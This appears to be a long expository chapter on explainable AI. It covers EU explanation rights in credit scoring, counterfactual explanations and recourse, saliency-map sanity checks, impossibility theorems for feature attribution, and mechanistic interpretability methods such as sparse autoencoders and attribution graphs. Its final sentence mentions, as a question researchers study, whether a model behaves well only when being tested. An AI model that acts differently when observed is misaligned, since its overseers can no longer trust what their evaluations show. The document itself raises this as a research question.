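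Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, concluded that the GDPR contained no binding right to an explanation. They read Article 15 as requiring only a general account of how a system works and what its consequences might be, which a company could give with a standard template. European data protection authorities had read it similarly. Other scholars thought the article covered the reasons for individual decisions, and in 2025 the court agreed with them. It used Recital 71 to interpret Article 15 and reasoned that nobody can contest a decision effectively without understanding the reasons for it. An earlier judgment, on the German credit agency SCHUFA, had already given "decision" a broad meaning in credit scoring, so an agency cannot easily avoid these obligations by saying that its customer made the final choice.

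Two newer laws apply even when the decision is not fully automated. Since 20 November 2026, EU consumer credit rules have provided for an explanation whenever a creditworthiness check involves automated processing of personal data, as SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) reports. Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that rely on certain high-risk systems, including most credit scoring. The organisation using such a system must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

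It is unclear when Article 86 starts to apply. The AI Act originally set 2 August 2026 as its general date of application. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has since moved the date for high-risk systems of this kind to 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* by the law firm Cuatrecasas. But another law firm, SRD Rechtsanwälte, warns in *Digital Omnibus AI* against assuming that every deadline has moved, since the new dates concern Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so on paper it seems to have applied since August 2026. The rules that define high-risk systems are in the postponed sections, though, so applicants may be unable to rely on Article 86 before December 2027.

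### The smallest change that reverses a decision

Although Wachter and colleagues thought the law did not require companies to explain individual decisions, they wanted companies to do so anyway. They proposed counterfactual explanations, such as telling someone with an income of £30,000 that £45,000 would have got her the loan. A company can produce such a statement without describing the inside of its model, so it reveals few trade secrets. They intended these explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, and get a better result next time. More than seven years later, the court's suggestion about changes in CK's data came close to this proposal.

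Finding the counterfactual is an optimisation problem:

min over x′, max over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the person's data, x′ the changed data, f the model, and y′ the output she wants. The first term penalises an x′ whose output differs from y′, and d measures how far x′ is from x. The program searches for the best x′, then raises λ and searches again until the output is close enough to y′. Unlike training, this search adjusts the data and keeps the model's weights fixed. Different random starting points can lead to different counterfactuals.

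For the distance, the paper suggests

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, a measure of how much people typically differ on it. Dividing by it puts pounds and years on a comparable scale. Summing absolute rather than squared differences tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

For our applicant, the closest counterfactual is the same application with a steady income. Adding only a guarantor would not change the decision, and adding both would change more than necessary.

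With numerical data the result depends heavily on d. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. They then asked what would have given each student an average prediction. These are the answers for one Black student whose predicted grade was below average:

| Distance measure | Grade average | Exam score | Race |
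|---|---|---|---|
| (The student's actual data) | 3.3 | 28.0 | Black |
| Squared differences, not rescaled | 5.3 | 28.9 | white |
| Squared differences, rescaled | 3.4 | 33.4 | white |
| Absolute differences, divided by MAD | 3.3 | 33.5 | white |

The first answer is useless because US grade averages normally stop at about 4. It arises because, without rescaling, two extra grade points count as a smaller change than a few exam points. The other two answers are more sensible, and all three show that the network used race. The counterfactuals for white students left their race unchanged, but this didn't mean that race was irrelevant to their predictions. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual shows only some of the facts a decision depends on.

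### From explanation to advice

Research on "recourse" tries to turn counterfactuals into advice that people can act on. Nobody can act on advice to change race, and even an ordinary counterfactual can be a poor plan. Suppose a larger lending model gives one point for every £1,000 of income and half a point for every £1,000 of savings, and an applicant is six points short. She needs £6,000 more income or £12,000 more savings. If the MAD is £10,000 for income and £30,000 for savings, the distances are 0.6 and 0.4. The method therefore favours the extra savings, which count as the smaller change because applicants differ more in their savings. But if she has just been offered a promotion, the extra income would be much easier to get.

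*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) describes this feasibility problem as central to the technical work on recourse. One common answer is to restrict the search, for example to changes in features that a person can influence. Such restrictions make counterfactuals more useful as advice but can make them less useful as evidence. If the bank's software may never change race, it will never produce a counterfactual like the law student's.

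Another difficulty is that one decision can have many counterfactuals. An applicant who answers "no" to all three questions on the loan form could get approval with an income and either savings or a guarantor, and the two changes are equally small. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people a varied set, which would work well in this example. With a hundred features, there may be thousands of counterfactuals, and the bank would still decide which ones an applicant sees.

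A more basic objection is that changing one feature in real life can change others. Wachter and colleagues' method treats features as independent. They defended this partly because errors in records can occur independently, and partly because accurate causal models are hard to build and explain. But the assumption can mislead someone who is planning what to do. She might change jobs to raise her income, then be refused because she has been in the new job for only a month.

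*Algorithmic Recourse* (2020) therefore looks for the smallest set of actions, and calculates what each action would do to the other features, before checking the model's answer. Imagine a bank that approves anyone whose income and savings add up to at least £47,000. An applicant earns £30,000 and has saved £4,000, so she is £13,000 short, and an ordinary counterfactual might tell her to earn £13,000 more. Suppose her savings follow the rule

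savings = 0.3 × income − £5,000

where the £5,000 reflects her personal circumstances and comes from her current figures. A raise of £10,000 would also increase her savings by £3,000 and so would be enough. The ordinary counterfactual asks too much of her.

This calculation is only as accurate as the rule about savings, and a bank will rarely know such rules for all its applicants. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) cites a proof that nobody can guarantee recourse without the full causal model. It also describes a method that requires only information about which features affect which others and finds advice with a high probability of working.

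Correct advice can stop working when the model changes. The closest counterfactual is usually only just enough for approval, so a slightly stricter model next year may refuse someone who has done exactly what the bank told her. *Optimal Robust Recourse with Lᵖ-Bounded Model Change* (2025) belongs to a line of research that looks for changes an applicant can make that will still work if the model shifts by no more than a set amount. These changes generally take more effort. A bank could also promise to honour its advice for a year, which would put some of the risk on the bank.

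Following the advice can change the model. Suppose a bank's software uses a monthly payslip as a sign of reliability because 80 of 100 past borrowers with payslips repaid. The bank advises rejected applicants to get one. Another 100 people do so through temporary jobs, but only 20 of them repay. After retraining, the estimated repayment rate for people with payslips falls from 80% to 50% (100 of 200). If the bank requires 60%, it will refuse the next person who follows its advice, along with people who have held steady jobs for years.

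In *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025) call advice "performatively valid" if anyone who follows it and would then be accepted by the original model is also accepted by the updated model, no matter how much of the new training data comes from people who followed the advice. Advice to get a steady income is more likely to meet this condition than advice to get a payslip, because a steady income probably does help people repay.

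### Evidence that a decision was wrong

Recourse helps someone who accepts the refusal and wants a different answer next time. CK wanted to challenge a decision that had already been made, and for this she needed evidence that it was wrong. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, argue that standard explanation methods rarely provide such evidence. They compare two rules:

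- What the bank does: approve if p̂(x̃) > τ
- What the facts warrant: approve if p(x) > τ

Here x̃ is the recorded data, x is the true data, p̂ is the model's estimate of the chance of repayment, and p is the true chance for people with those features. The threshold τ reflects how much risk the bank accepts. If the two rules lead to different decisions, then by its own standards the bank should reverse its decision.

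Suppose that, according to a counterfactual explanation, £1 more income would have got an applicant her loan. She objects that two almost identical people should get the same answer. If she is right, the model has made a mistake about one of them, but it may be the imaginary applicant with the extra pound, whom the bank should also have refused. Similarly, a LIME score might imply that asking for a larger loan improves her chances. That sounds absurd, but the model could be wrong about larger loans and right about hers. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that when an explanation conflicts with the applicant's intuition, even a correct intuition establishes only an error somewhere near her case. They extend the argument to anchors, which are rules that almost always fix a prediction.

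They analyse whether a decision was accurate and set aside complaints about discrimination. A counterfactual that changes someone's race can be relevant to such a complaint, although Wachter and colleagues note that using race does not by itself prove illegal discrimination. Günther and colleagues prove a different limit, that a counterfactual can give people no information about a complex model's other predictions.

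Freiesleben and colleagues propose giving people other kinds of evidence instead. If the bank wrongly recorded that our applicant has no steady income, she can correct the form and show that the model would then approve her. To do this, she needs to see her data and run the model on changed inputs. Glenn Rodríguez found an error on his COMPAS form but could not show that it had affected his score, because he had no way to run the model on corrected inputs.

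Wachter and colleagues had expected counterfactuals to help with such errors. An applicant with a steady income will notice the mistake if she hears "if you had a steady income". Huang and Grote consider counterfactuals an inefficient way to find errors in data. A counterfactual about income would not reveal that the bank had mixed up her savings with someone else's, but a copy of her record would.

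An applicant could also present evidence that the model never considered, such as a signed contract for a permanent job starting next month. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, with ideal models, using more evidence can't increase the expected number of wrong decisions. A real bank has no model for every document an applicant might bring, so she would have to argue that her evidence matters, and someone would have to judge how much.

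The third kind of evidence comes from the Rashomon set, the many models that fit the data about equally well. Suppose the bank could have ended up with any of ten such models, and four would approve her while six would refuse. Only one answer is correct, so either the four or the six are wrong, and a model picked at random has at least a 40% chance of being wrong about her. This does not mean that her refusal has a 40% chance of being wrong, since all six refusals may be correct. But it shows that the outcome depended partly on an arbitrary choice, which a bank would find hard to defend as certain.

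The paper argues that the GDPR may already give people rights to all of this, and that a company offering only XAI explanations has not done enough. The right to state one's view readily covers new evidence, and the court's remark about changes in CK's data supports letting people test other inputs. The claim about rival models is weaker, because the Dun & Bradstreet judgment doesn't mention them. Rival models would also cost the most, since the bank would have to train and maintain several.

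Lawyers and XAI researchers have not yet agreed on what the law requires of these methods. *Explainable AI for the EU Right to Explanation*, a 2026 systematic review by Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya and Marco Huber, found that the literature meant to connect the two fields mostly fails to, according to SmarterArticles. Fresz, Brajovic and colleagues (2024) derived separate requirements for XAI from data protection, product safety and liability, and the duties of company managers, so there may be no single standard of legal adequacy. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked legal experts what they expected from explanations under the GDPR. The unsettled legal questions they list include whether people can contest the explanation itself. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), which uses credit scoring as its example, rejects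 explainability as the goal and argues for "justifiable" AI.

Huang and Grote would keep counterfactuals but let applicants choose them, by submitting a limited number of altered forms and seeing what the model decides. Eight attempts would reveal the whole three-feature lending rule, but a few dozen would reveal little of a model with hundreds of inputs, so a company could keep most of its model secret. CK could have used the same facility to submit her own data unchanged and find out whether the model really gave her the very good score that Dun & Bradstreet had reported.

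## Two tests of whether an explanation reflects the model

A saliency map is harder to check than a counterfactual, which an applicant can test herself if she can submit altered forms. The map marks the pixels that supposedly led an image classifier to its answer, and people tend to judge it by whether the marks fall on the right object. A 2018 experiment that became a standard test of explanation methods showed how unreliable this judgment is. A newer test uses mathematics to work out what a person could conclude about a model from a correctly computed explanation, and often they could conclude nothing.

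### Randomising the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, noticed that some saliency maps look much like the output of an edge detector, a classical tool that finds sharp transitions in a picture. An edge detector uses no trained model at all. A map can therefore outline a bird neatly without containing any information about how a network recognised it. They proposed two tests:

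- In the weight test, researchers compute a map for a trained network, replace the network's weights with random numbers, and compute the map again.
- In the label test, they shuffle the labels of the training pictures and train a second network until it has memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels. They then compare its maps with those of a network that learned the right ones.

If the map hardly changes, it can't depend on what the network learned. In the main version of the weight test, Adebayo and colleagues started at the output and randomised one layer or block after another, comparing maps at each stage. For Inception v3, a large image network, this took 17 stages.

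| Method | How it makes a map | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | Measures how strongly the output responds to each pixel | Passed |
| Grad-CAM | Weights the regions picked out by the last convolutional layer by their effect on the class score | Passed |
| Guided Backpropagation | Computes gradients but sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network | Failed |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Multiplies Grad-CAM by Guided Backpropagation | Failed |
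| Integrated Gradients, Gradient × Input | Multiply gradients by the input or its distance from a baseline | Mixed |

Guided Backpropagation's maps stayed the same however many layers had random weights. In the label test, the maps changed somewhat, but most of a handwritten zero still had positive scores even though the network had learned nothing about zeros.

The mixed results come from multiplying by the input. Suppose three pixels have brightness 10, 1 and 0, and a model multiplies them by weights of 2, −1 and 3. Gradient × Input gives scores of 20, −1 and 0. With random weights of −1, 3 and −2, the scores are −10, 3 and 0. The ranking is the same both times if we ignore the signs, because the bright pixel dominates and the black one always gets zero, but it is reversed if we keep them. Adebayo and colleagues saw the same effect in Inception v3. The outline of a bird remained visible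 after several stages of randomisation, while the rank correlation with signs fell to zero almost immediately.

Later papers summarise these results differently. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) counts only two methods as fully passing. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists Integrated Gradients as passing both tests and leaves the entries for LIME and Kernel SHAP blank in its table.

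### Criticism of the test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of pictures may have caused some of the failures. A standard picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a random network and a trained one could both reasonably respond to it. Similar maps would then reveal little about the method. Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which the two networks should respond to different things. In one, each picture combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted both halves for the random network but only the espresso for the trained one, so it passed. However, Yona and Greenfeld drew this conclusion by looking at example maps, and the original test was meant to replace that kind of visual judgment.

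Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two further problems. The first is that noise scores very well. They proved that a common measure of similarity between maps is very low when a map's pixels are random and unrelated, so a method that produced meaningless dots would pass easily. Plain gradients are often noisy, which may partly explain why they did so well.

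The second problem arises when only the upper layers are random. If the intact lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, nothing computed from them can depend on the grass, and a faithful map should leave it blank both before and after the upper layers are randomised. A good method should therefore produce somewhat similar maps. This objection is much weaker when every layer is random, and Guided Backpropagation's maps did not change even then.

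The result can also depend on how researchers measure similarity. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), one method's maps before and after randomisation had a cosine similarity of 0.963, which suggests almost nothing had changed. But the parts of the picture that each map ranked in the top tenth for importance overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance.

None of these critics disputes that an explanation should depend on the model, but they question whether the test can rank methods. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) therefore uses it only as a supplementary check. Failing the test on a well-chosen task counts against a method, but passing shows only that the method's output changes when the model does.

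### Convincing maps and correct ones

The edge detector's output is plausible but not faithful, since it looks like an explanation of a network that the detector never used. LIME's highlights on the snow behind a husky were faithful but implausible. Snow seems the wrong way to recognise an animal, but the classifier did rely on it. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unifying VXAI* that someone who sees an odd map cannot tell whether the model or the explanation method is at fault. A sensible-looking map can also mislead, because a bad explanation method can hide a model's faults.

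Asking users does not solve this. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, report that most explanations, correct or not, make users more satisfied.

Many researchers have still judged explanations by whether they look reasonable. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at twelve leading computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. Of these, 33% offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples that looked reasonable, while 58% included a quantitative evaluation and 22% a user study. The share with only anecdotal evidence was falling, but 73 papers measured just one of the review's twelve properties of a good explanation. That property was often agreement with what people already believed, which is closer to plausibility than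 to faithfulness.

More recent counts measure other things. Moshkovitz and colleagues counted the papers that claimed to check faithfulness, but did not count those that offered only anecdotes. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) reports that 0.7% of XAI papers have evidence from human evaluation. Nauta and colleagues' figure was 22%, but the two figures don't show a trend, because the lower one comes from a keyword search of a much broader literature and would miss a user study in a paper without the right keywords.

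### Why faithfulness has no single measure

Dembinsky and colleagues sorted the automatic measures in 362 publications into 41 groups. Some of this variety is unavoidable, because people mean different things when they ask whether an explanation agrees with a model.

A deletion test removes or changes the features with the highest scores and measures how much the model's output changes. A retraining test also removes those features from the training data, trains a new model, and measures how much accuracy falls. Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed the retraining test in 2018 because a picture with missing pixels is unlike the images used to train the original network, so the network's output might change for that reason alone. They found that several popular explanation methods ranked pixels no better than chance.

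The two tests can conflict, as in the bank's payslip question, where payslips and steady income always go together but the model uses only income. Suppose an explanation of our applicant's refusal gives all the weight to income. Changing her income on the form reverses the decision, so the explanation does well on the deletion test. But if the bank removes income from its training data, the new model can use payslips instead and be just as accurate. The retraining test then suggests that income did not matter, but only because the data contain the same information twice. The bank's current model does use income, as the deletion test shows.

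The weight test measures whether an explanation changes at all when the model does. Random scores would pass it but fail a deletion test. Binder and colleagues found a similar reversal with real methods. Guided Backpropagation did worse than plain gradients, Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients on the weight test, but clearly better when the researchers covered parts of a picture and recorded the effect on the output.

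The same difficulty arose in a dispute about language models. Many of these models contain attention weights, which determine how much the model draws on each word, and researchers often displayed them as an explanation. In 2019 Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace objected that the weights often agreed poorly with gradients and with the effect of deleting words. They could also find very different weights that gave almost the same prediction. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied that these alternative weights had been constructed separately for each prediction, which did not show that a trained model would use them. They added that the existence of a second explanation doesn't make the first one false. Jain and Wallace's objection holds if an explanation must be the only possible account of a prediction, but this is a demanding standard. For example, if an applicant has no income and also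 has no savings or guarantor, each is a true reason for her refusal.

Stefanowski (2026) writes in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* that XAI still lacks a unified way to evaluate explanations. Anyone designing a single score would have to decide in advance which of these questions matters.

### What an explanation rules out

An explanation can be perfectly faithful and still useless. For example, "The model refused you because its output was 'refuse'" is true of every refused applicant. Günther and colleagues (2025, revised 30 November 2026) therefore say that an explanation should also narrow down how the model might behave, beyond what the prediction already reveals.

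Suppose our applicant knows only that the bank uses some yes-or-no rule based on income, savings and a guarantor. There are eight possible forms, and a rule can approve or refuse each of them, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Half of them refuse her. Each further piece of information removes some of the remaining 128:

| What she learns | Rules still possible |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 256 |
| The model refused her | 128 |
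| Also the counterfactual: with a steady income, she would have been approved | 64 |
| Or the anchor: everyone without a steady income is refused | 16 |
| Or her exact SHAP scores (−10/24, +2/24 and −1/24) | 1 |

The last three rows each assume that she receives only one explanation. If she knows that all eight forms are equally likely, only the bank's actual rule gives her those three SHAP scores, so with enough patience she could work out the whole model from them.

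To define informativeness in general, let F be the set of models that a person considers possible, f the actual model and x₀ the case to be explained. Two smaller sets matter:

- F_predict contains every model in F that gives the same output as f for x₀.
- F_explain contains every model in F_predict that would also receive the same explanation.

The explanation is informative if, on a random sample of other cases, there is a nonzero chance that the models in F_explain allow fewer combinations of outputs than the models in F_predict. The loan counterfactual meets this condition because a random applicant may have exactly the form it describes.

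The theorems instead concern features, such as income, that can take any value in a range. The chance that a random applicant has exactly a given income is zero. A fact about one exact form therefore no longer limits what the model might do with anyone else, unless something prevents the output from changing abruptly.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
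| Gradient | Any differentiable function, or any polynomial | The gradient is limited in size and cannot change too fast |
| SHAP, marginal version | A decision tree of any depth | The tree's depth has a known limit |
| Anchor that holds for most cases | A decision tree of any depth | The tree's depth has a known limit |
| Anchor that holds for every case | – | The model is a decision tree, even a very deep one |
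| Counterfactual with no guarantee that it is the closest | A decision tree of any depth, or any continuous function | The tree's depth has a known limit |
| Counterfactual known to be the closest | – | The model is a decision tree of any depth, or any continuous function |

The proof for SHAP explains why the loan example came out so differently. Her scores depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for people who share at least one exact feature value with her. If features are continuous, a random sample will almost certainly contain nobody who shares a value with her. A sufficiently deep tree can put each person in the sample into a separate tiny compartment, give them any output, and adjust its outputs elsewhere to restore the average. Her scores stay the same, so they can't be used to infer the model's outputs for the sample. This isn't possible in the loan example because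 seven of the eight forms, including her own, share an answer with hers, and the average then determines the output for the eighth.

The result also covers additive models, which sum a separate contribution from each feature. SHAP usually works best on these models, since it recovers how far each contribution is from its average. But if the contribution of income can jump arbitrarily, its value at £30,000 does not limit its value at £30,001. A person who can see the whole curve for income can see both values. Günther and colleagues also prove that any finite number of uninformative explanations of these kinds remains uninformative when combined (for anchors, if they don't overlap).

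### An earlier impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, had reached a similar conclusion about a narrower group of methods. Their theorem covers methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, whose scores have two properties. The scores add up to the difference between the output and a baseline average, and in a model that adds up its features' effects, each feature's score depends only on that feature.

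A user wants to know whether a higher income would raise or lower the output for an applicant who earns £30,000. Three models with income as their only feature show why this can be hard to answer. The three incomes in the table are equally common.

| Model | £20,000 | £30,000 | £40,000 | Her SHAP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Falling | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Flat | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

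With one feature, the score is just her output minus the average, which is zero in all three models. A raise would help her under the first model, hurt her under the second and make no difference under the third. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for flexible models such as neural networks, a similar construction is always possible. They state the result in terms of a statistical test that uses only the score:

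specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Here, specificity is the chance of a correct answer when, for example, the output rises with income, and sensitivity is the chance when it falls. Each is calculated for the least favourable model of that kind. Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 for both, and no use of the score can guarantee a better combination. They cite a study of cancer trials which concluded that eligibility criteria with Shapley values near zero had no effect on patients' survival. A value of zero is consistent with the flat model, which would support that conclusion, but also with the other two models.

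Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem covers a specific question about changing a feature near one case, and they show that a plain gradient can answer it if the change is small enough. Günther and colleagues' theorem covers any conclusion about the model's other predictions, and their negative results include gradients, anchors and counterfactuals. Both results hold even when the scores are calculated exactly, so a more accurate estimate would not help. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) adds that scores for single features can fail even on very simple functions if some features are correlated, and proposes scoring groups of features instead.

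### Do real models behave this badly?

One objection is that these are worst cases. A tree with a separate compartment for every applicant is possible, but no sensible bank would use one. Günther and colleagues study what a person can conclude with certainty and leave conclusions that are only very likely for future work.

Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments partly answer the objection. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, including one on credit approval, and used explanations to predict what would happen if one feature changed by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients predicted about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but they too were close to guessing on images. Ordinary training therefore did not make SHAP useful for this purpose, but it did make some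 networks regular enough for local methods to work. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the networks trained on tabular data were quite simple, which fits Günther and colleagues' conjecture that only simple models have useful local explanations everywhere.

They recommend answering such questions by running the model many times. If the output cannot change too steeply, they calculate that about 20,000 runs of a model with ten features would detect over 90% of the cases where a 5% change in a feature moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms. A bank could do this in moments, but the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

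Günther and colleagues would instead add guarantees to the explanation. A bank could state how deep its decision tree is or how fast its model's output can change. It could also prove that no smaller change would have reversed a decision. But the guarantee has to match what the applicant wants to know. If the bank tells her that an income of £45,000 is the smallest change that would have got her the loan, she knows that every application closer to her own would fail, but not whether £46,000 would succeed. To know that, she also needs her score at £45,000 and a limit on how quickly the model's score can change. Most programs that search for counterfactuals don't prove that they have found the closest one.

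The definition of "informative" also does not measure how much a person learns. An explanation qualifies if it restricts the model's behaviour in even a tiny region. For trees of limited depth, the proof uses a sample with about as many people as the tree could have final compartments, which is about a million at a depth of 20. An applicant could therefore receive a technically informative explanation and learn almost nothing from it. The theorems cover only tabular data, and Günther and colleagues leave text and large language models for later work.

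Ulrike von Luxburg, who co-wrote the paper, is due to speak about these results and the EU's AI Act in Paris on 9 December 2026, according to the NeurIPS (2026) conference programme. In her abstract, she questions whether post hoc explanations of complex models are suitable for legal use. The argument is strongest for a regulator, who wants to know how a bank treats people in general and cannot infer this from a few explained decisions. It is weaker for an individual applicant, who can learn something true about her own case from a counterfactual she can check, even if she learns nothing about anyone else's.

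## Circuits and sparse autoencoders, inside or outside explainable AI

Günther and colleagues' theorems apply to people who see only a model's predictions and explanations of them. Anyone with access to the network itself can also study the intermediate values it calculates. Most research of this kind is now called mechanistic interpretability. Some reference works list it as a branch of XAI, and Moshkovitz and colleagues count it among post hoc XAI methods, but many of its researchers distinguish it from saliency maps and SHAP scores.

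### Concepts that a person supplies

Each layer of a network turns an input into a list of numbers called activations. The list can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Much research on networks' internals assumes that an idea such as "striped" corresponds to a direction in this space, so that the activations for stripier pictures lie further along it.

In 2018 Been Kim, Martin Wattenberg and colleagues built a concept-based method on this assumption, called TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors). To find out whether stripes matter to a network that recognises zebras, it works as follows:

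1. A person collects pictures of stripes and some random pictures.
2. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets by their activations in one layer. The direction v, at right angles to the classifier's boundary, stands for "striped".
3. For each of many zebra pictures, the program calculates whether a tiny step along v would raise the network's score for "zebra".

TCAV score = share of zebra pictures for which ∇h(a) · v > 0

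Here a is a picture's activations and h is the part of the network that turns them into the zebra score. If the step raises the zebra score for 80 of 100 pictures, the concept's score is 0.8. The program repeats the procedure with other random pictures and rejects any concept that scores no differently from "concepts" made of random pictures.

TCAV can express concepts that LIME cannot. For example, a person could test whether a model relies on sepia colouring by giving TCAV some sepia photographs. But the result depends on the examples. If all the striped pictures are also brightly lit, the direction TCAV finds for stripes may partly represent brightness. TCAV is also limited to concepts that people think to test.

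### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A sparse autoencoder finds directions first and leaves people to work out what they mean. Single neurons would be simpler to study, but many respond to several unrelated things. Tatsat and Shater (2025), in *Beyond the Black Box*, a paper by two analysts at Barclays, describe the usual explanation, "superposition": a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so the concepts have to share. They give the autoencoder's equations as

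h = ReLU(W_enc x + b) and x′ = W_dec h

The encoder turns the activations x into a longer list h, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry in h is a feature, and the matching column of W_dec is its direction. The decoder adds up the active directions to get x′, a reconstruction of x. Training minimises

L(x) = ‖x − x′‖² + α‖h‖₁

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second adds up the entries of h and multiplies the sum by α, which pushes most of the entries to zero.

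Suppose a tiny network must store the three facts on the loan form in two neurons. It represents a steady income as (1, 0), savings as (−0.5, 0.87) and a guarantor as (−0.5, −0.87), three directions 120 degrees apart. Our applicant has only savings, so her activations are (−0.5, 0.87), and neither neuron alone represents savings. An autoencoder with three features could reconstruct this point with h = (0, 1, 0). It could also use (1, 2, 1), because equal amounts of the three directions cancel out. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the penalty is α for the first and 4α for the second, so training favours the first, in which only the savings feature is active.

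An applicant with all three facts would produce (0, 0), the same as an applicant with none. Superposition therefore works well only if the facts rarely occur together. The penalty also distorts the answer a little. With α at 0.2, the loss is lowest when the savings feature is 0.9 instead of 1, since this adds 0.01 to the reconstruction error and reduces the penalty by 0.02.

The features of a real model come without names. Researchers often have a language model read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and propose a label, such as "references to London". The label is a hypothesis, since it may fit those texts but miss what the feature responds to elsewhere.

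### From Dallas to Austin

A circuit is a group of components that together carry out part of a model's computation. One well-known example, the induction head, helps a language model continue "ABABA" with "B" by attending to what came after an earlier "A".

Researchers test a proposed circuit by intervening in the network. They can switch a component off (ablation), replace its activations with those from a run on a different input (patching), or push the activations along a feature's direction (steering). If the proposed circuit is real, the output should change as they predicted.

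In March 2025 Jack Lindsey, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published a series of such tests on the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one, they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model correctly answered "Austin". It might have memorised a link between the two cities, or it might have first identified the state as Texas and then recalled its capital.

To find out, the researchers replaced part of the network with an imitation made of sparse features and calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer. In the resulting attribution graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to favour "Austin". The graph also contained a more direct route from Dallas to Austin, so both guesses were partly right. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features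 from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

That is much better evidence than a graph that merely looks sensible. But Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in their long survey of the subject, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that changing a behaviour by intervention is a much weaker result than identifying its mechanism precisely. The swap shows that the Texas features affect the answer, but not how much else does. The imitation reproduces the original network imperfectly, and the graph includes error terms for what the imitation misses. The method also takes the model's attention as given, so it doesn't explain why the model attended to particular words. The researchers grouped related features by hand, and reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

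### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, which were losing credibility at the time. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, found that the term had since acquired four meanings:

| Meaning | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network |
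| Broad technical | Any research on a network's internals |
| Narrow cultural | Anything by members of the mechanistic interpretability community |
| Broad cultural | All interpretability research, especially on language models |

The cultural meanings arose by historical accident. Olah's research began with image models, where examining circuits was a departure from existing work. When he and others moved on to language models around 2021, they entered a field that had studied neurons, attention and internal representations for years. Many newcomers came from outside the field because they worried about catastrophic risks from AI, and until mid-2023 they mostly published on blogs and forums that the older community didn't read. Established researchers complained that the newcomers were rediscovering known methods. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), the newcomers replied that their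 detailed explanations gave deeper insight.

Some of the resulting distinctions are hard to defend on technical grounds. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, classed activation patching as mechanistic in a popular guide, but not the paper he credited with the technique. Researchers later used gradient-based attribution, which the term was meant to exclude, to find circuits. Saphra and Wiegreffe add that research money and student interest gave the older community good reasons to adopt the label too.

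Barez and colleagues return to something close to the narrow technical meaning of "mechanistic". An analysis must study a model's internals and support causal claims by intervening on those internals. SHAP, LIME and saliency maps don't qualify because they identify which inputs matter but not the computation that connects them to the output. This definition is usable for classifying methods, but it doesn't separate the two communities. TCAV comes close to meeting both conditions, since it examines the network's internals and calculates the effect of a small change there, yet people usually class it as XAI. The researchers overlap too. Wattenberg, who helped invent TCAV and SmoothGrad, also co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025).

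### Who the explanations are for

A better reason to keep the two apart is that they have different purposes. An attribution graph with hundreds of features would not give CK the concise, plain explanation that the Court of Justice requires. It is meant for researchers, who may want to know how a model stores facts or whether it behaves well only when someone is testing it.

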